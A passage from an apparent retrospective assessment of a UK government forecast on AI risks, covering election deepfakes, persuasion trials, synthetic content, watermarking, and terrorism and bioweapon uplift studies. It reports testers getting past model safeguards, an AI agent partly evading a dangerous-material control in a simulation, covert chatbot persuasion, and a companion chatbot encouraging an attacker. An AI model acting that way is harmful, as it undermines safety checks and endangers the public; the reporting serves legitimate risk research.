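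Reports described 69% of these incidents as harmful. That figure probably overstates the typical harm, because the researchers took their cases from the media, and journalists have more reason to write about a malicious fake than a harmless one. IPIE acknowledged that their effect on any particular election was hard to measure.

The Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national institute for data science and AI, looked for individual AI-generated items that had gone viral and confirmed 16 during the UK general election of July 2024, as IET's *Researchers find no evidence that AI-generated content impacted recent European elections* (2024) reported. It found 11 in the French and European Parliament elections, according to Biometric Update's *Turing research discounts deepfake influence on elections as govts ramp up regulation*. The US campaign had far more, though the institute considered the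 volume moderate.

Stockwell, in *Written evidence from The Alan Turing Institute*, told a parliamentary committee in January 2025 that there was no conclusive evidence of a meaningful effect on any election result that year. He gave two reasons. First, there was little AI-made disinformation compared with, for example, false statements by politicians and influencers. Second, people who consumed deepfakes often already agreed with the message, so the fakes hardened existing divisions more than they won over undecided voters.

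The computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan reached a similar conclusion from WIRED magazine's worldwide list of cases. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *We Looked at 78 Election Deepfakes*, they found no intent to deceive in 39 of the 78 cases. One candidate with laryngitis, for example, openly used a clone of his own voice to talk to voters. Kapoor and Narayanan estimated that each of the 39 deceptive items would have cost no more than a few hundred dollars to make without AI, using actors or photo editors.

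### Small effects or poor measurement?

A few hundred dollars is not much for one fake, but a thousand at that price would cost hundreds of thousands of dollars. Kapoor and Narayanan respond that getting people to see and believe lies has always been harder than producing them, and that cheaper production does not help much with this. They also argue that people seek out misinformation that fits their existing views, so extra fakes mostly compete for the same partisans' attention.

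Other researchers think the evidence is too thin for any such conclusion. Brennen, Sanderson and de la Puerta (2025), in *When it comes to understanding AI's impact on elections*, report that months of work on an archive of AI use in American politics produced just 71 examples. Google and Meta labelled some political adverts as digitally created but left the label out of the data researchers could download, so the team had to search the adverts by eye for a line of small grey text. They also asked political consultants for examples and received very few, perhaps because voters dislike the use of AI.

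Lists of cases are also likely to be incomplete, because someone will probably report a fake video of a party leader but not a few hundred competent posts from an AI-run account. Even a complete list could not show how people would have voted without the fakes.

Comparing AI content with other falsehoods is more informative. The News Literacy Project, an American charity, found that "cheap fakes", such as a slowed-down video or a photo from another event, were seven times as common as AI content in misinformation about the 2024 US election. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) cites an estimate that about 1% of content flagged as misleading on social media is AI-generated. These figures also depend on someone recognising AI content, but they would have to be wrong by a very large factor for AI to have been the main source of political falsehoods in 2024.

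### The elections of 2025 and 2026

By 2025 the fakes were better and some had a different purpose. *From Deepfake Scams to Poisoned Chatbots* (Stockwell, 2025) describes attempts to reduce turnout and to plant false material in the data that chatbots draw on. In October 2025, days before Ireland's presidential election, a fake news broadcast showed the candidate Catherine Connolly withdrawing from the race. She won easily. But a fake like this can work without changing anyone's political views, so the argument that misinformation reaches only people who already agree with it is less reassuring here.

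The Canadian Centre for Cyber Security showed that this kind of risk can be given a probability. Before the April 2025 election, its *Cyber Threats to Canada's Democratic Process* (2025) judged it "very unlikely", or roughly a 10–30% chance, that disinformation or AI-enabled cyber activity would fundamentally undermine the vote. This did not happen. The UK assessment could have included a similar judgement about the general election due by January 2025.

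AI became much more visible in politics after the later deadline. The Wesleyan Media Project, which tracks political advertising, found more than 220 adverts with AI-generated material in the 2026 US midterm campaign, according to Raw Story's *GOP goes wild on deep fake campaign ads* (2026). Most of the adverts did not tell voters that they used AI. Walker (2026) puts spending on such adverts at more than $137 million (*More Than $137 Million Has Been Spent on AI-Generated Political Ads*).

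Foreign operations also became more ambitious. In October 2026 OpenAI reported that Iranian operatives had used ChatGPT to invent seven journalists and place almost 100 fabricated stories with small and medium-sized news outlets (Ahmed, 2026, *LLMs Are Still Making Election Deepfakes Just Days Before the US Midterms*). Using real publications let the operatives reach existing audiences instead of having to build their own. Microsoft had already identified a China-based operation around Taiwan's January 2024 election as the first confirmed case of a state using AI-made material to influence a foreign vote.

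British campaigns changed less. Full Fact's *From AI videos to dodgy bar charts* (2026) reports that the fact-checking charity came across several AI-made images and videos before the May 2026 elections. But its biggest investigation was into misleading bar charts on party leaflets, which it has written about for more than a decade.

### Can AI persuade better than people?

Early experiments supported the assessment's statement that AI could persuade people on political issues, but AI writing was only about as persuasive as human writing. In one study of 25,982 people, cited in the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, AI-written messages moved opinions on policy by 9 percentage points and human messages by 8. In another study, of 8,221 people, AI propaganda had an effect of 21 points, compared with 23 for real covert propaganda.

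*Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (Chen, Kalla and Le, 2026) tested seven leading models on 19,145 people and found that conversations with them were more persuasive than standard campaign adverts. People's choice between candidates is harder to influence. PsyPost's *AI can change political opinions* describes American trials in which a chat of about six minutes moved support for a candidate by nearly 4 points on a 100-point scale.

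*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) is the most demanding comparison of AI and human persuasion, covering 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people. In the main experiments, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with an AI system or a person, and rated it again. The researchers compared the change in these ratings with the change among people who had chatted about something non-political.

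| Human persuaders | Their effect (points) | AI's lead over them (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary people | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Best performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The debaters had all reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition. They chose the issues, were paid for preparation time and could win up to £1,000. In coaching, they could practise against the AI that had beaten them and see what it would have written in their place.

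AI's advantage seems to come from the amount of information it can supply. It wrote 294 words per reply, almost instantly, while debaters wrote 54 and took about a minute and a half. When the researchers held AI to human length and speed, it did no better than the coached debaters. The number of checkable claims in a conversation predicted well how persuasive it was, and inaccurate claims were about as persuasive as accurate ones. These findings support the warning about more persuasive disinformation, although the experiments tested ordinary policy advocacy.

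Participants could also give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. AI increased the average gift by 21.3p, compared with 6.6p for canvassers from a firm that had raised funds for the charity.

Most of the effect on opinions faded. When the researchers contacted participants again five to ten months later, AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. The effect on donations had also disappeared at a follow-up about four and a half months after the conversations.

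The assessment also warned of "hyper-targeted content". AI can produce it, but Argyle et al. (2025) found that messages tailored to individuals were not much more persuasive than a single generic message. Some other studies found that personalisation adds about 3 points, while others found little or no effect.

### Why doesn't success in a trial mean influence at scale?

Persuasion trials pay people to talk to a chatbot, but a campaign has to find people who are willing to. Chen, Kalla and colleagues (2025), in *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose*, divide persuasion into receiving a message and then accepting it. The average effect on a population is roughly the share of people who receive the message multiplied by its effect on them. If a conversation moves opinion by 12.9 points but only 1% of voters have one, the average voter moves by about 0.13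 points. If the effect then fades to 1.9 points, the average falls to about 0.02 points.

Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, tested both steps in more natural conditions. They built a chatbot similar to commercial ones and recruited 3,160 registered voters in California, Florida and South Dakota, who used it for four weeks before the experiment began. For the next eight weeks, one group's chatbot argued against the user's view of universal basic income (a regular state payment to everyone) whenever the subject came up naturally. A second group used an ordinary chatbot. A third group also used an ordinary chatbot, then had one openly persuasive conversation at the end.

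| | Eight weeks of covert argument | One open conversation |
|---|---|---|
| Effect on attitudes (standard deviations) | 0.034 | 0.36 |
| Effect on support for a $1,500 monthly payment | 1 percentage point | 21 percentage points |

The 1-point shift could be due to chance, since its margin of error (−1.6 to 3.7 points) includes zero. The effect on the broader measure of attitudes, which combines three questions, was barely statistically significant.

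The researchers first had trouble reaching people. After five weeks, only a third of the covert group had had a conversation that mentioned basic income, so the researchers added economic news and suggested topics to the chatbot's home page. Even then, 40% never encountered the subject. People generally don't talk to chatbots much about politics. In late September 2026, weeks before the midterms, elections and voting accounted for about 0.5% of American conversations with Claude.

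The rarity of the covert argument explains only part of the tenfold gap between the covert and open conversations. Being in the covert group raised the chance of hearing the intended argument by 51 percentage points. Dividing the overall effect of 0.034 standard deviations by 0.51 gives an effect of about 0.07 on the people the argument reached, still only a fifth of the effect of the open conversation. Reach therefore accounts for a factor of about two in the gap, and the argument's weaker effect on the people who heard it accounts for a factor of about five. The covert chatbot typically spent 54 words per conversation on basic income, compared with 212 in the open one.

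A company could instruct its chatbot to argue harder, but users might notice. Even with this restrained version, users were more likely to think the chatbot was biased and less willing to keep using it.

The trial does not rule out influence by other routes. It tested one issue and one change to a chatbot's instructions, but a company could instead train a model to be more persuasive. It also did not test AI-run social media accounts, which can join existing discussions. Velez and colleagues point out that even very small effects could matter in a close election.

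### Did political risks catch up with digital ones?

By the end of 2025, nobody had shown that AI had caused political damage on the scale of its other documented harms. Criminals had used it to extort hospitals and steal millions of dollars, a Chinese state group had used it for espionage, and analysts had found thousands of AI-made abuse videos. The most dramatic election case of the period was in Romania, where the constitutional court annulled a presidential election in December 2024 after its first round. But the intelligence the government published was mainly about coordinated TikTok accounts and paid influencers, with little about AI.

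Many experts had shared the drafters' expectations. In January 2024 the World Economic Forum ranked misinformation and disinformation as the most severe short-term global risk. If "significant" referred to how worried people were, the claim came true. Britain may also have been lucky to escape a real danger, because a well-timed fake could decide a very close election even if most fakes have no effect.

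Election results also don't measure harm to individuals. During the 2024 campaign, people made pornographic deepfakes of female British politicians, several of whom described their distress. Stockwell warned that such deepfakes could discourage women from standing for office, a risk the assessment did not mention.

### How much online content is synthetic?

Whether the claim about synthetic media was right depends on what counts as synthetic media. The assessment explained the term as "deepfakes", which suggests realistic images, sound and video. Nobody has measured those across the internet. The term usually also includes text, for which the evidence is much better.

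The marketing agency Graphite ran a random sample of 55,400 English-language articles from a public web archive through three AI detectors. According to Axios' *AI hasn't overtaken human writers online* (2026), AI had written most of the text in 36% of new articles within a year of ChatGPT's launch and 48% within two. The share has stayed near half since early 2025.

Other measures give very different figures. *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (2026) used more than 5 million pages of all kinds, in many languages, and found AI-generated text on nearly 25% by August 2026. Ahrefs, which sells search-marketing tools, analysed 900,000 new pages and put the share with at least some AI content at 74% in 2025. Its figure is high because it counts pages with even one AI-written paragraph, while Graphite counts only articles written mostly by AI. Detectors also make mistakes, and many writers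 now use AI to edit their own drafts.

What people publish is also a poor guide to what others see or hear.

| Content | AI share of what people publish | AI share of what people see or hear |
|---|---|---|
| Articles in English | About half of new articles since early 2025 | 14% of Google's top-ranked articles (2025) |
| Music on the streaming service Deezer | 34% of daily uploads in November 2025, 44% in April 2026 | About 0.5% of streams in November 2025, 1–3% in April 2026 |
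| Short videos | Unknown | 21% on YouTube (2025) and nearly 60% on TikTok (2026), for new accounts |

The search figure is also from Graphite, as reported by To Vima. The study of 5 million pages found a similar pattern. AI text was least common on the pages most central to the web's network of links, and it was less common on government and university sites than on commercial ones.

The gap is widest in music. Deezer's *AI-generated tracks now represent 44% of all new uploaded music* (2026) also says that 85% of the streams of AI tracks in 2025 were fraudulent, meaning that many came from programs run to collect royalties. By June 2026, AI tracks made up more than half of uploads on peak days. Deezer keeps AI music out of its recommendations, so the audience for it may be larger on other services.

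Video is the exception, because recommendation systems show people a lot of AI content. Kapwing, which makes video-editing software, opened a new YouTube account and recorded the first 500 short videos YouTube showed it. AI had generated 104 of them, according to The Decoder's *One in five YouTube Shorts shown to new users is AI-generated slop*. The Next Web's *Nearly 60% of TikTok videos shown to new users are AI slop* reports a later test of TikTok. A new account has no viewing history, so these figures may not apply to established users.

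The claim was therefore correct for newly published text, whether "by 2026" means the beginning or the end of that year. It was much more accurate than a 2022 Europol estimate that AI would generate 90% of online content by 2026. But most of the AI-generated material is marketing, entertainment or spam, so its volume is weak evidence for the "pollution" of public debate that the drafters feared.

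### Watermarks and labels

Developers mark AI content in two main ways. They can attach a signed record of where a file came from, but this disappears if someone takes a screenshot or a website strips it out. They can also hide a pattern in the content itself, such as tiny changes to the pixels of an image. To watermark text, the software slightly favours certain words according to a secret key, and a detector with the key checks whether those words appear more often than expected by chance. Rewriting the text weakens the pattern, and a short message may contain too few words to test. People who run open-weight models can usually turn the watermark off.

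These methods had not become a reliable way to recognise AI content by either deadline, or by late 2026. Ahmed and colleagues at the Brennan Center, an American policy institute, tested popular chatbots between February and August 2026. Most could not identify AI-made images, audio or video, even material they had created themselves. This is only indirect evidence about watermarks, because a specialised detector might find a mark that a chatbot does not look for. But it shows that voters could not rely on a chatbot to tell them whether a picture was genuine.

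Britain's Electoral Commission began testing deepfake detection before the May 2026 elections. The system looks for fake audio and video that misrepresents candidates or misleads voters about how to vote.

Reliable detection might not solve the problem anyway. *Slapping an “AI-generated” label on political messages* (Hedrih, 2026) describes an experiment in which more than 1,500 Americans read messages about public policy. The messages moved opinions by almost 10 points, and telling readers that AI had written them made no difference, although most believed the label. A label may work better on a fake video, because viewers learn from it that the event never happened, whereas learning that AI wrote an argument doesn't show that the argument is wrong.

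### Did trust fall?

The British Social Attitudes survey asks people how often they trust governments of any party to put the nation's needs above their party's interests. The share who answered "almost never" rose from 23% in 2020 to 45% in autumn 2023, around the time of the assessment, and was about the same a year later. Political scandals and falling living standards are much more likely than AI to have caused the rise, since few people had used AI before 2023.

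The lack of change after 2023 is some evidence against a large AI effect by the first deadline, but it is not conclusive. Britain elected a new government in July 2024, and a change of government often raises trust for a while, which could have hidden a decline from other causes.

In a 2024 Turing Institute survey, more than 90% of respondents were concerned that deepfakes could increase distrust or manipulate opinion, but only about 6% recalled seeing a political deepfake, according to UK Election Analysis' *The AI election that wasn't*. Cooke (2026) wrote in The Independent that by May 2026 about one in three British voters said they had seen one. The surveys may have asked different questions, and people can mistake a real video for a fake.

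The Scottish Election Study's *Fake news, real concern* (2026) found that people who worried about deepfakes also tended to worry about the health of the electoral process, whichever party they supported. This could mean that deepfakes reduce trust in elections, or that people who already distrust elections expect more deepfakes.

Warnings about AI may themselves reduce public trust. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Don't Panic Yet* argues that alarm about AI could reduce trust in democracy and satisfaction with it. In 2024 people accused a real British parliamentary candidate of being an AI invention because his profile picture looked edited, and he received online abuse. In 2026 the Scottish National Party lightened a billboard in a photograph of its leader, and some social media users then doubted that the event in the photograph had taken place.

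## Was it right about terrorism and weapons?

The assessment was right that terrorists would try to use AI and that supply chains would still hold back sophisticated physical attacks. By the end of 2025, AI clearly helped untrained people write better plans for difficult biological work, but in the largest laboratory trial of that year it gave them at most a modest advantage in doing such work. Two bombers in the United States had used chatbots, but apparently learned little from them that they could not have found elsewhere.

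### Six claims and one probability

The UK Government made six claims about terrorism and weapons in the assessment, and gave a probability for only one.

| Claim | Strength | 1 January 2025 | 31 December 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI improves terrorists' propaganda, radicalisation, recruitment, funding, weapons development and attack planning | "Has the potential" | Plausible, with few public cases | Terrorists had tried several of these uses, with unknown success |
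| AI helps violent people assemble knowledge for attacks, including chemical, biological and radiological ones | "Can be used" | Correct, but the gain over an internet search was unclear | Correct, with a clear gain in tests on biology |
| Companies' safeguards vary in effectiveness | Statement about 2023 | Still true | Still true |
| Other barriers persist, such as components, equipment and tacit knowledge | "Will" | Correct | Correct |
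| Those barriers are falling, and AI speeds this up | "Could" | Unclear | Probably correct for know-how, with little evidence on materials |
| Dependence on physical supply chains remains an impediment to sophisticated physical attacks | Almost certain (95–100%) | Correct | Correct |

Most of the public evidence is about biological weapons. Companies and researchers have concentrated on these because a disease could spread far beyond its first victims. They have published much less about chemical weapons and very little about radiological ones, so the verdicts on those are less certain.

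The prime minister's summary was less cautious than the assessment. Sunak warned that AI "could make it easier to build chemical or biological weapons", which agrees with the assessment. But he didn't mention that an attacker would still need components, equipment and skills, or that supply chains would almost certainly remain an obstacle.

### Propaganda and recruitment

Ken McCallum, the head of MI5, said in October 2025 that terrorists had tried to use AI for propaganda, weapons research and reconnaissance of targets. These are three of the six uses in the assessment. He gave no figures and did not say how well the attempts had worked, so his statement confirms that terrorists were interested but not that AI had made them more dangerous.

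In January 2024 Jonathan Hall, the lawyer who independently reviews Britain's terrorism laws, described talking to chatbots that users had created on Character.AI. One presented itself as a leader of Islamic State and tried to recruit him. Hall pointed out that only a person can commit a terrorism offence, and that it is hard to identify who is legally responsible for a chatbot's words. In July 2025 he recommended a ban on creating or possessing computer programs designed to stir up racial or religious hatred.

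Hall was looking for extremist chatbots, so his experience does not show how often people come across them by accident or whether anyone has joined a terrorist group because of one. The persuasion trials by Hackenburg and colleagues give some cause for concern, but they were about ordinary government policies, and joining a violent movement is a much bigger step than changing one's mind about a policy.

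The claim about propaganda was a safe prediction, because a group that already makes posters and videos can use AI to translate them or produce more of them. No official British figures show whether this increased recruitment.

### Attackers who used chatbots

A relevant British case predated the assessment. On Christmas Day 2021, Jaswant Singh Chail broke into the grounds of Windsor Castle with a crossbow, intending to kill the Queen. He had exchanged more than 5,000 messages with an AI companion on the app Replika. The companion responded approvingly when he told it he was an assassin. A court sentenced him to nine years in October 2023, three weeks before the assessment came out. The chatbot encouraged him but gave him no technical help. He was seriously mentally ill, so it is hard to know how much difference the encouragement made.

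The first well-known case of a bomber using a chatbot came on 1 January 2025, the earlier deadline. Matthew Livelsberger, an American soldier, shot himself in a Tesla Cybertruck outside a Las Vegas hotel just before the vehicle exploded. Seven other people had minor injuries. Police said he had used ChatGPT while planning the attack, and the local sheriff called it the first such case he knew of in the United States. OpenAI said the chatbot had given him publicly available information and warned him against illegal activity.

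In May 2025 a man set off a car bomb outside a fertility clinic in Palm Springs, California, killing himself and injuring four people. Federal investigators said he had used an AI chat program to research explosives. They also accused a second man of sending him a large quantity of chemicals. The bomber therefore still depended on someone else for his materials, which is the kind of dependence the drafters had in mind, but he obtained them.

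None of these cases shows that an attack would have failed without AI. People made bombs with information from books and websites long before chatbots existed. Police may miss some cases, because they learn about a suspect's chatbot use only if they search a device or obtain records from the company. But hundreds of millions of people used chatbots by 2025, so some attackers would have used one even if it gave them no advantage over a search engine.

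### How do researchers measure uplift?

Studies of uplift usually compare people who have AI with people who have only the internet. Uplift is hardest to measure for tacit knowledge, which Anthropic's *Why do we take LLMs seriously as a potential source of biorisk?* (2025) describes as technical skill that is hard to put into words and received wisdom that nobody has written down. For example, a beginner who has never seen a healthy sample cannot follow an instruction to continue once the sample "looks healthy".

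The easiest tests to run ask a model questions and compare its answers with experts' answers. In the UK AI Security Institute's tests, experts scored 44% on questions about biology experiments that had gone wrong. A model first beat them in mid-2024, and by late 2025 the best models scored more than 80%. In mid-2025 models also overtook experts on questions that included photographs of laboratory work. Many of these tests are now too easy to be useful. Epoch AI's *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk* finds that models quickly approached perfect scores on most of the public multiple-choice tests.

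A high score shows that a model can give correct answers, but a novice also has to ask the right question, recognise a bad answer and act on a good one. Researchers therefore run planning exercises, in which people write a plan with or without AI and experts grade it. The most realistic method is a laboratory trial, in which novices attempt harmless practical tasks that require some of the same skills as dangerous work.

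### Planning exercises

The first large exercises found that generative AI gave attackers little extra help. For a study published by the research institute RAND in January 2024, Mouton, Lucas and Guest recruited 15 teams of three people to plan biological attacks in four scenarios. All the teams had the internet and some also had a chatbot. The chatbots made no measurable difference to how workable the plans were.

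The study had only 15 teams spread over four scenarios, so it could have missed a real effect. *RAND report finds no effect of current LLMs*, a forum post, highlights the researchers' own warning that their method was sensitive to who was on each team. Walsh (2024), in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, thought the conclusion that language models do not increase the risk of an attack might be overstated, because the study tested only planning.

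OpenAI published a similar study the same month. It gave 100 people, half biologists with doctorates and half students, tasks related to creating a biological threat. Experts with access to GPT-4 scored an average of 0.88 points higher for accuracy on a ten-point scale than experts without it, and students with access scored 0.25 points higher than students without it. Neither difference was statistically significant.

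Those studies tested the models of 2023, and the results changed as the models improved. The UK AI Security Institute asked people without scientific training to write instructions for a demanding virology procedure. Those with AI had 4.7 times the odds of writing feasible instructions as those with only the internet (margin of error 2.8 to 7.9). Odds are the ratio of successes to failures, so if 20% of the internet-only group had succeeded, for example, about 54% of the AI group would have.

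Anthropic ran its own trials, in which participants had up to two days to write a plan for acquiring a biological weapon and some were given a version of its Claude model without safeguards. People who used Claude Opus 4, released in May 2025, scored much higher than people with only the internet, and their plans had far fewer critical failures. Each group had only 8 to 10 people, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Human uplift trials* (2025). Of the seven leading AI companies the institute compared in July 2025, only Anthropic had reported a trial of this kind.

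An attack plan improved with AI can still have serious flaws. According to The Stack's *Claude 4 of blackmail bioweapons and bad code*, Anthropic found that both of its new models made mistakes serious enough to stop many would-be attackers from succeeding.

*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) is the widest comparison, covering eight sets of biology problems that people can solve at a computer. The researchers gave 57 people with little or no experience of complex biology up to 13 hours for the longest tasks. Those with AI were about four times as accurate as those with only the internet. Novices with AI also beat experts working without it on three of the four sets with expert scores.

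The models often did better alone than when a novice used them, so the participants were not getting the most out of the models. Only ten people completed all the written and multiple-choice tasks, so the exact size of the effect is uncertain. But the gap is too large to dismiss, and it is consistent with the British result.

By late 2026 the internet was no longer the only standard of comparison. Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a small planning trial that compared the company's new model, Beam, with Kimi K3, a Chinese model that was already available. Such a comparison is a sensible way to decide whether releasing one more model adds to the danger. However, if every company compares its model with the last one released, each increase can look small while the total danger keeps growing.

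### Trials in the laboratory

Anthropic's first laboratory trial, in 2024, had only eight participants and found no uplift. Everyone, including those who had only the internet, did surprisingly well at the tasks. The tasks were fairly basic, but Anthropic took the result as a sign that tacit knowledge may be less of an obstacle than many people assume.

*Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues, 2025) describes a trial with ten staff of Los Alamos National Laboratory who had never worked in a biology laboratory. They had about three days to get bacteria to produce a harmless protein. Three of the five who used OpenAI's o1 model finished at the first attempt, compared with one of the five who had only the internet. If AI made no difference, a gap at least this large in its favour would still occur by chance about a quarter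 of the time. After a second attempt, four people in the o1 group and three in the internet-only group had finished.

AI could also mislead beginners. In early sessions, a version of ChatGPT that could see and speak repeatedly told volunteers to press a red button on equipment that had no red button. The later version did not make this mistake, but its answers were so detailed that they slowed volunteers down.

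Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, ran a much larger trial between June and August 2025. They randomly assigned 153 people with minimal laboratory experience to use either the internet alone or the internet plus the leading models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, without the companies' safety filters. Participants spent eight weeks in a fully equipped laboratory. Without being taught how, they attempted harmless tasks that together resembled the steps of making a virus.

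| | With AI | Internet only |
|---|---|---|
| Success at all three core tasks, as the researchers assumed beforehand | 40.4% | 18.8% |
| Success at all three core tasks, as experts and superforecasters predicted | 27.0% | 12.0% |
| Actual success at all three core tasks | 5.2% | 6.6% |
| Actual success at growing cells, one of the three tasks | 68.8% | 55.3% |

Four people with AI and five without it completed the core tasks. Both forecasts had been far too high, overestimating how well novices would do in general as well as how much AI would help them.

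AI may still have helped people in the trial. So few people finished that the trial would have had only about a 36% chance of detecting an effect even if AI had doubled their odds of success. Combining the results of all the tasks, the researchers estimated that AI made success at a typical task about 1.4 times as likely. The true figure could plausibly be anywhere from 0.74 to 2.62, so AI may have slightly reduced the chance of success, but it is unlikely to have tripled it. People with AI also tended to get further through each task before they failed.

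Part of the problem was a lack of practical skill. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model, probably because a video can show a technique that is difficult to describe. But the models' advice was also a problem. In November 2026, *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, by Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, re-examined the participants' conversations and found that the models had frequently given incorrect advice. Newer models were more accurate. This makes the trial less reassuring about the future, because developers can correct bad advice much more easily than they can give beginners practical skill.

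The UK AI Security Institute is more positive about AI's usefulness in the laboratory. It reported that novices could succeed at hard practical tasks with a model's help, and that those who used the model more were more likely to succeed. But it gave no success rates, and keener participants may have both used the model more and worked harder. In the trial by Hong and colleagues, heavier use of AI did not predict success at growing cells.

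Across these studies, AI helps much more with computer work than with laboratory work. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review of the field, reaches the same conclusion. It adds that people with some university training in biology may gain more than complete novices, because they can ask more precise questions and judge the answers. If so, trials with novices may miss the people AI helps most.

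### Stronger safeguards in 2025

In 2025 two leading AI companies considerably strengthened their safeguards because they could no longer be confident that their models were too weak to help with terrorism or weapons development.

Anthropic acted first, under a policy that requires extra protection for any model that could significantly help people with a basic scientific education to obtain, produce or use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) explains that the company had not established whether Claude Opus 4 could give such help, but "could not rule out the need" for the protections. Separate AI models now check what users ask and what Claude answers, and block a narrow range of dangerous material as it appears. These checks covered only biological weapons at first. Anthropic also pays outsiders to find ways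 round them.

OpenAI followed in July. It had warned in June that coming models would probably reach the "High" risk level in its safety rules, according to Axios' *OpenAI warns models with higher bioweapons risk are imminent* (2025). A model reaches that level in biology if it could meaningfully help a novice cause severe harm. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025) states that the company had no "definitive evidence" that its new agent could do this, but would treat it as High as a precaution. OpenAI did the same with its main models afterwards, and its *GPT-5.6 August update* shows that it was still doing so in 2026.

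These decisions are weaker evidence of danger than they may seem. When a company says "We cannot rule it out", that reflects how hard the tests are to interpret as well as what the model can do. Companies also have a motive to make their products sound powerful. However, stronger safeguards use computing power and sometimes block legitimate scientists, so a company would be unlikely to adopt them just for publicity.

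OpenAI had seven specialists each test its agent for several hours. They thought it could greatly help graduate students and researchers moving into a new field, but that inexperienced users would still need laboratory skills and good judgement. The agent also made mistakes that could set back someone with moderate experience by months and cost them thousands of dollars.

The new safeguards made misuse harder but did not prevent it. The UK AI Security Institute tested two leading models released six months apart, trying to get each to answer forbidden questions about biology. Its experts got past the first model's safeguards in 10 minutes but needed more than seven hours for the second's. They eventually got past the safeguards of every system they tested. Simple, widely known tricks worked on some other companies' models, and anyone who downloads an open-weight model can cheaply remove its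 safeguards.

In the study by Zhang and colleagues, about 90% of participants said they had little difficulty getting the information they needed, even with the safeguards on. Most of the models they used predated the stronger protections. The claim that safeguards varied was therefore true throughout the period, and the gap between the best and worst safeguards probably widened.

### Do physical barriers still matter most?

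Specialists disagree about how far lack of skill protects the public. Sceptics of the danger can point to Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese cult with trained scientists and plenty of money. Its attempted biological attacks in the 1990s failed, though it killed more than a dozen people with a chemical weapon. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025), published just after the earlier deadline, acknowledged that AI was lowering some barriers but considered substantial expertise and resources still necessary. *AIが生物兵器を生む日*, from MIT Technology Review's Japanese edition, notes that quite a few scientists think existing countermeasures are enough.

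By contrast, in *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier*, Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak argue that governments should not rely on attackers' inexperience for security. They work at SecureBio, which tries to prevent biological attacks, and draw on about 60 years of laboratory experience between them and their colleagues. They think the simplest ways to misuse biology need only basic skills. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* also moved towards this view, stating that AI could supply some kinds of tacit knowledge.

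The trial by Hong and colleagues supports both sides. More than half of the novices who had only the internet learned to grow cells, which the researchers had expected to be hard without a teacher. But more than nine in ten people in both groups failed to complete the core tasks, even with eight weeks in a well-stocked laboratory. Basic skills are evidently easier to learn than many people thought, but most beginners still can't complete a long procedure.

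If beginners can already learn a skill from the internet, AI adds little to the danger. It adds most where they can't, but good advice would be enough to teach them. Better models could therefore make a large difference to the steps where the models of 2025 gave wrong answers, but much less to steps that depend on practice.

The assessment gave a probability for only one judgement, which was about physical supply chains, and none of this tests it. Hong and colleagues provided the laboratory and materials, so their participants only had to choose from a list. The other laboratory trials also supplied what people needed. A real attacker would have to find, buy and receive everything without attracting attention.

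The judgement was correct at both deadlines. There is no publicly known case of AI enabling a terrorist to carry out a sophisticated chemical, biological or radiological attack, but this alone proves little because such attacks were extremely rare before AI too. A stronger reason to accept the judgement is that a chatbot cannot supply materials or equipment. The judgement would be wrong only if attackers could get these without any real difficulty, and nothing suggests that they could. The 95–100% probability was justified, but mainly because the wording was so easy to satisfy. An official deciding how much to spend on controls would also have needed to know how many would-be attackers this obstacle was likely to stop.

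Obtaining supplies was also becoming less of an obstacle, for reasons that had little to do with AI. Anthropic points to cheaper genetic materials, standard kits and easier access to laboratory equipment. Britain issued guidance in October 2024 asking makers of synthetic DNA to check their customers and orders, but compliance was voluntary.

AI may eventually help people get round such checks. In 2025 outside testers gave OpenAI's agent a simulated task that involved evading a control on dangerous material, and it partly succeeded. *ABC-Bench* (Liu, Nedungadi and colleagues, 2026) later tested AI agents on three computer-based tasks, including one about the screening of orders, and every agent did better than the typical human expert on all three. Nobody obtained anything dangerous in these tests, but they show that a supply chain depends partly on information, and AI is strongest at handling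 information.

Automation could also weaken the skills barrier. In another task, agents wrote instructions for a laboratory robot, and in three practical checks the robot assembled harmless DNA from one model's instructions. A person with such a robot would need less manual skill, but for now they would also have to buy the robot.

In September 2026, after both deadlines, Anthropic reported five cases in which trained scientists had used Claude for worrying biological research (Gounder, 2026, *Anthropic report*). The assessment had concentrated on people who lacked expertise, but someone who already has a laboratory, a supplier and practical experience faces few of the barriers it listed.

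## How accurate was it as a set of forecasts?

The assessment scored well on the usual measure of forecasting accuracy, the Brier score, where 0 is perfect and always answering 50% gives 0.25. Fifteen of its 19 judgements with probability bands had clear enough outcomes to score, and their average was 0.053. But seven of those 15 were close to certain from the start. The prediction that most clearly failed, about political risks, had no probability attached, so it doesn't count towards the score.

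### How the scoring works

The first step is resolution, which means using a stated test to decide whether each event happened by a stated date. The Brier score then averages the squared differences between the forecast probabilities and the outcomes (1 if the event happened, 0 if it didn't).

The yardstick gives ranges, but scoring requires a single number for each band. The midpoint is the natural choice because if a probability is equally likely to be anywhere between 25% and 35%, the best single estimate is 30%. *The Value of Precision in Probability Assessment* (Friedman, Baker and colleagues, 2018) also used midpoints to turn words into numbers.

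| Term | Midpoint | Score if the event happens | Score if it does not |
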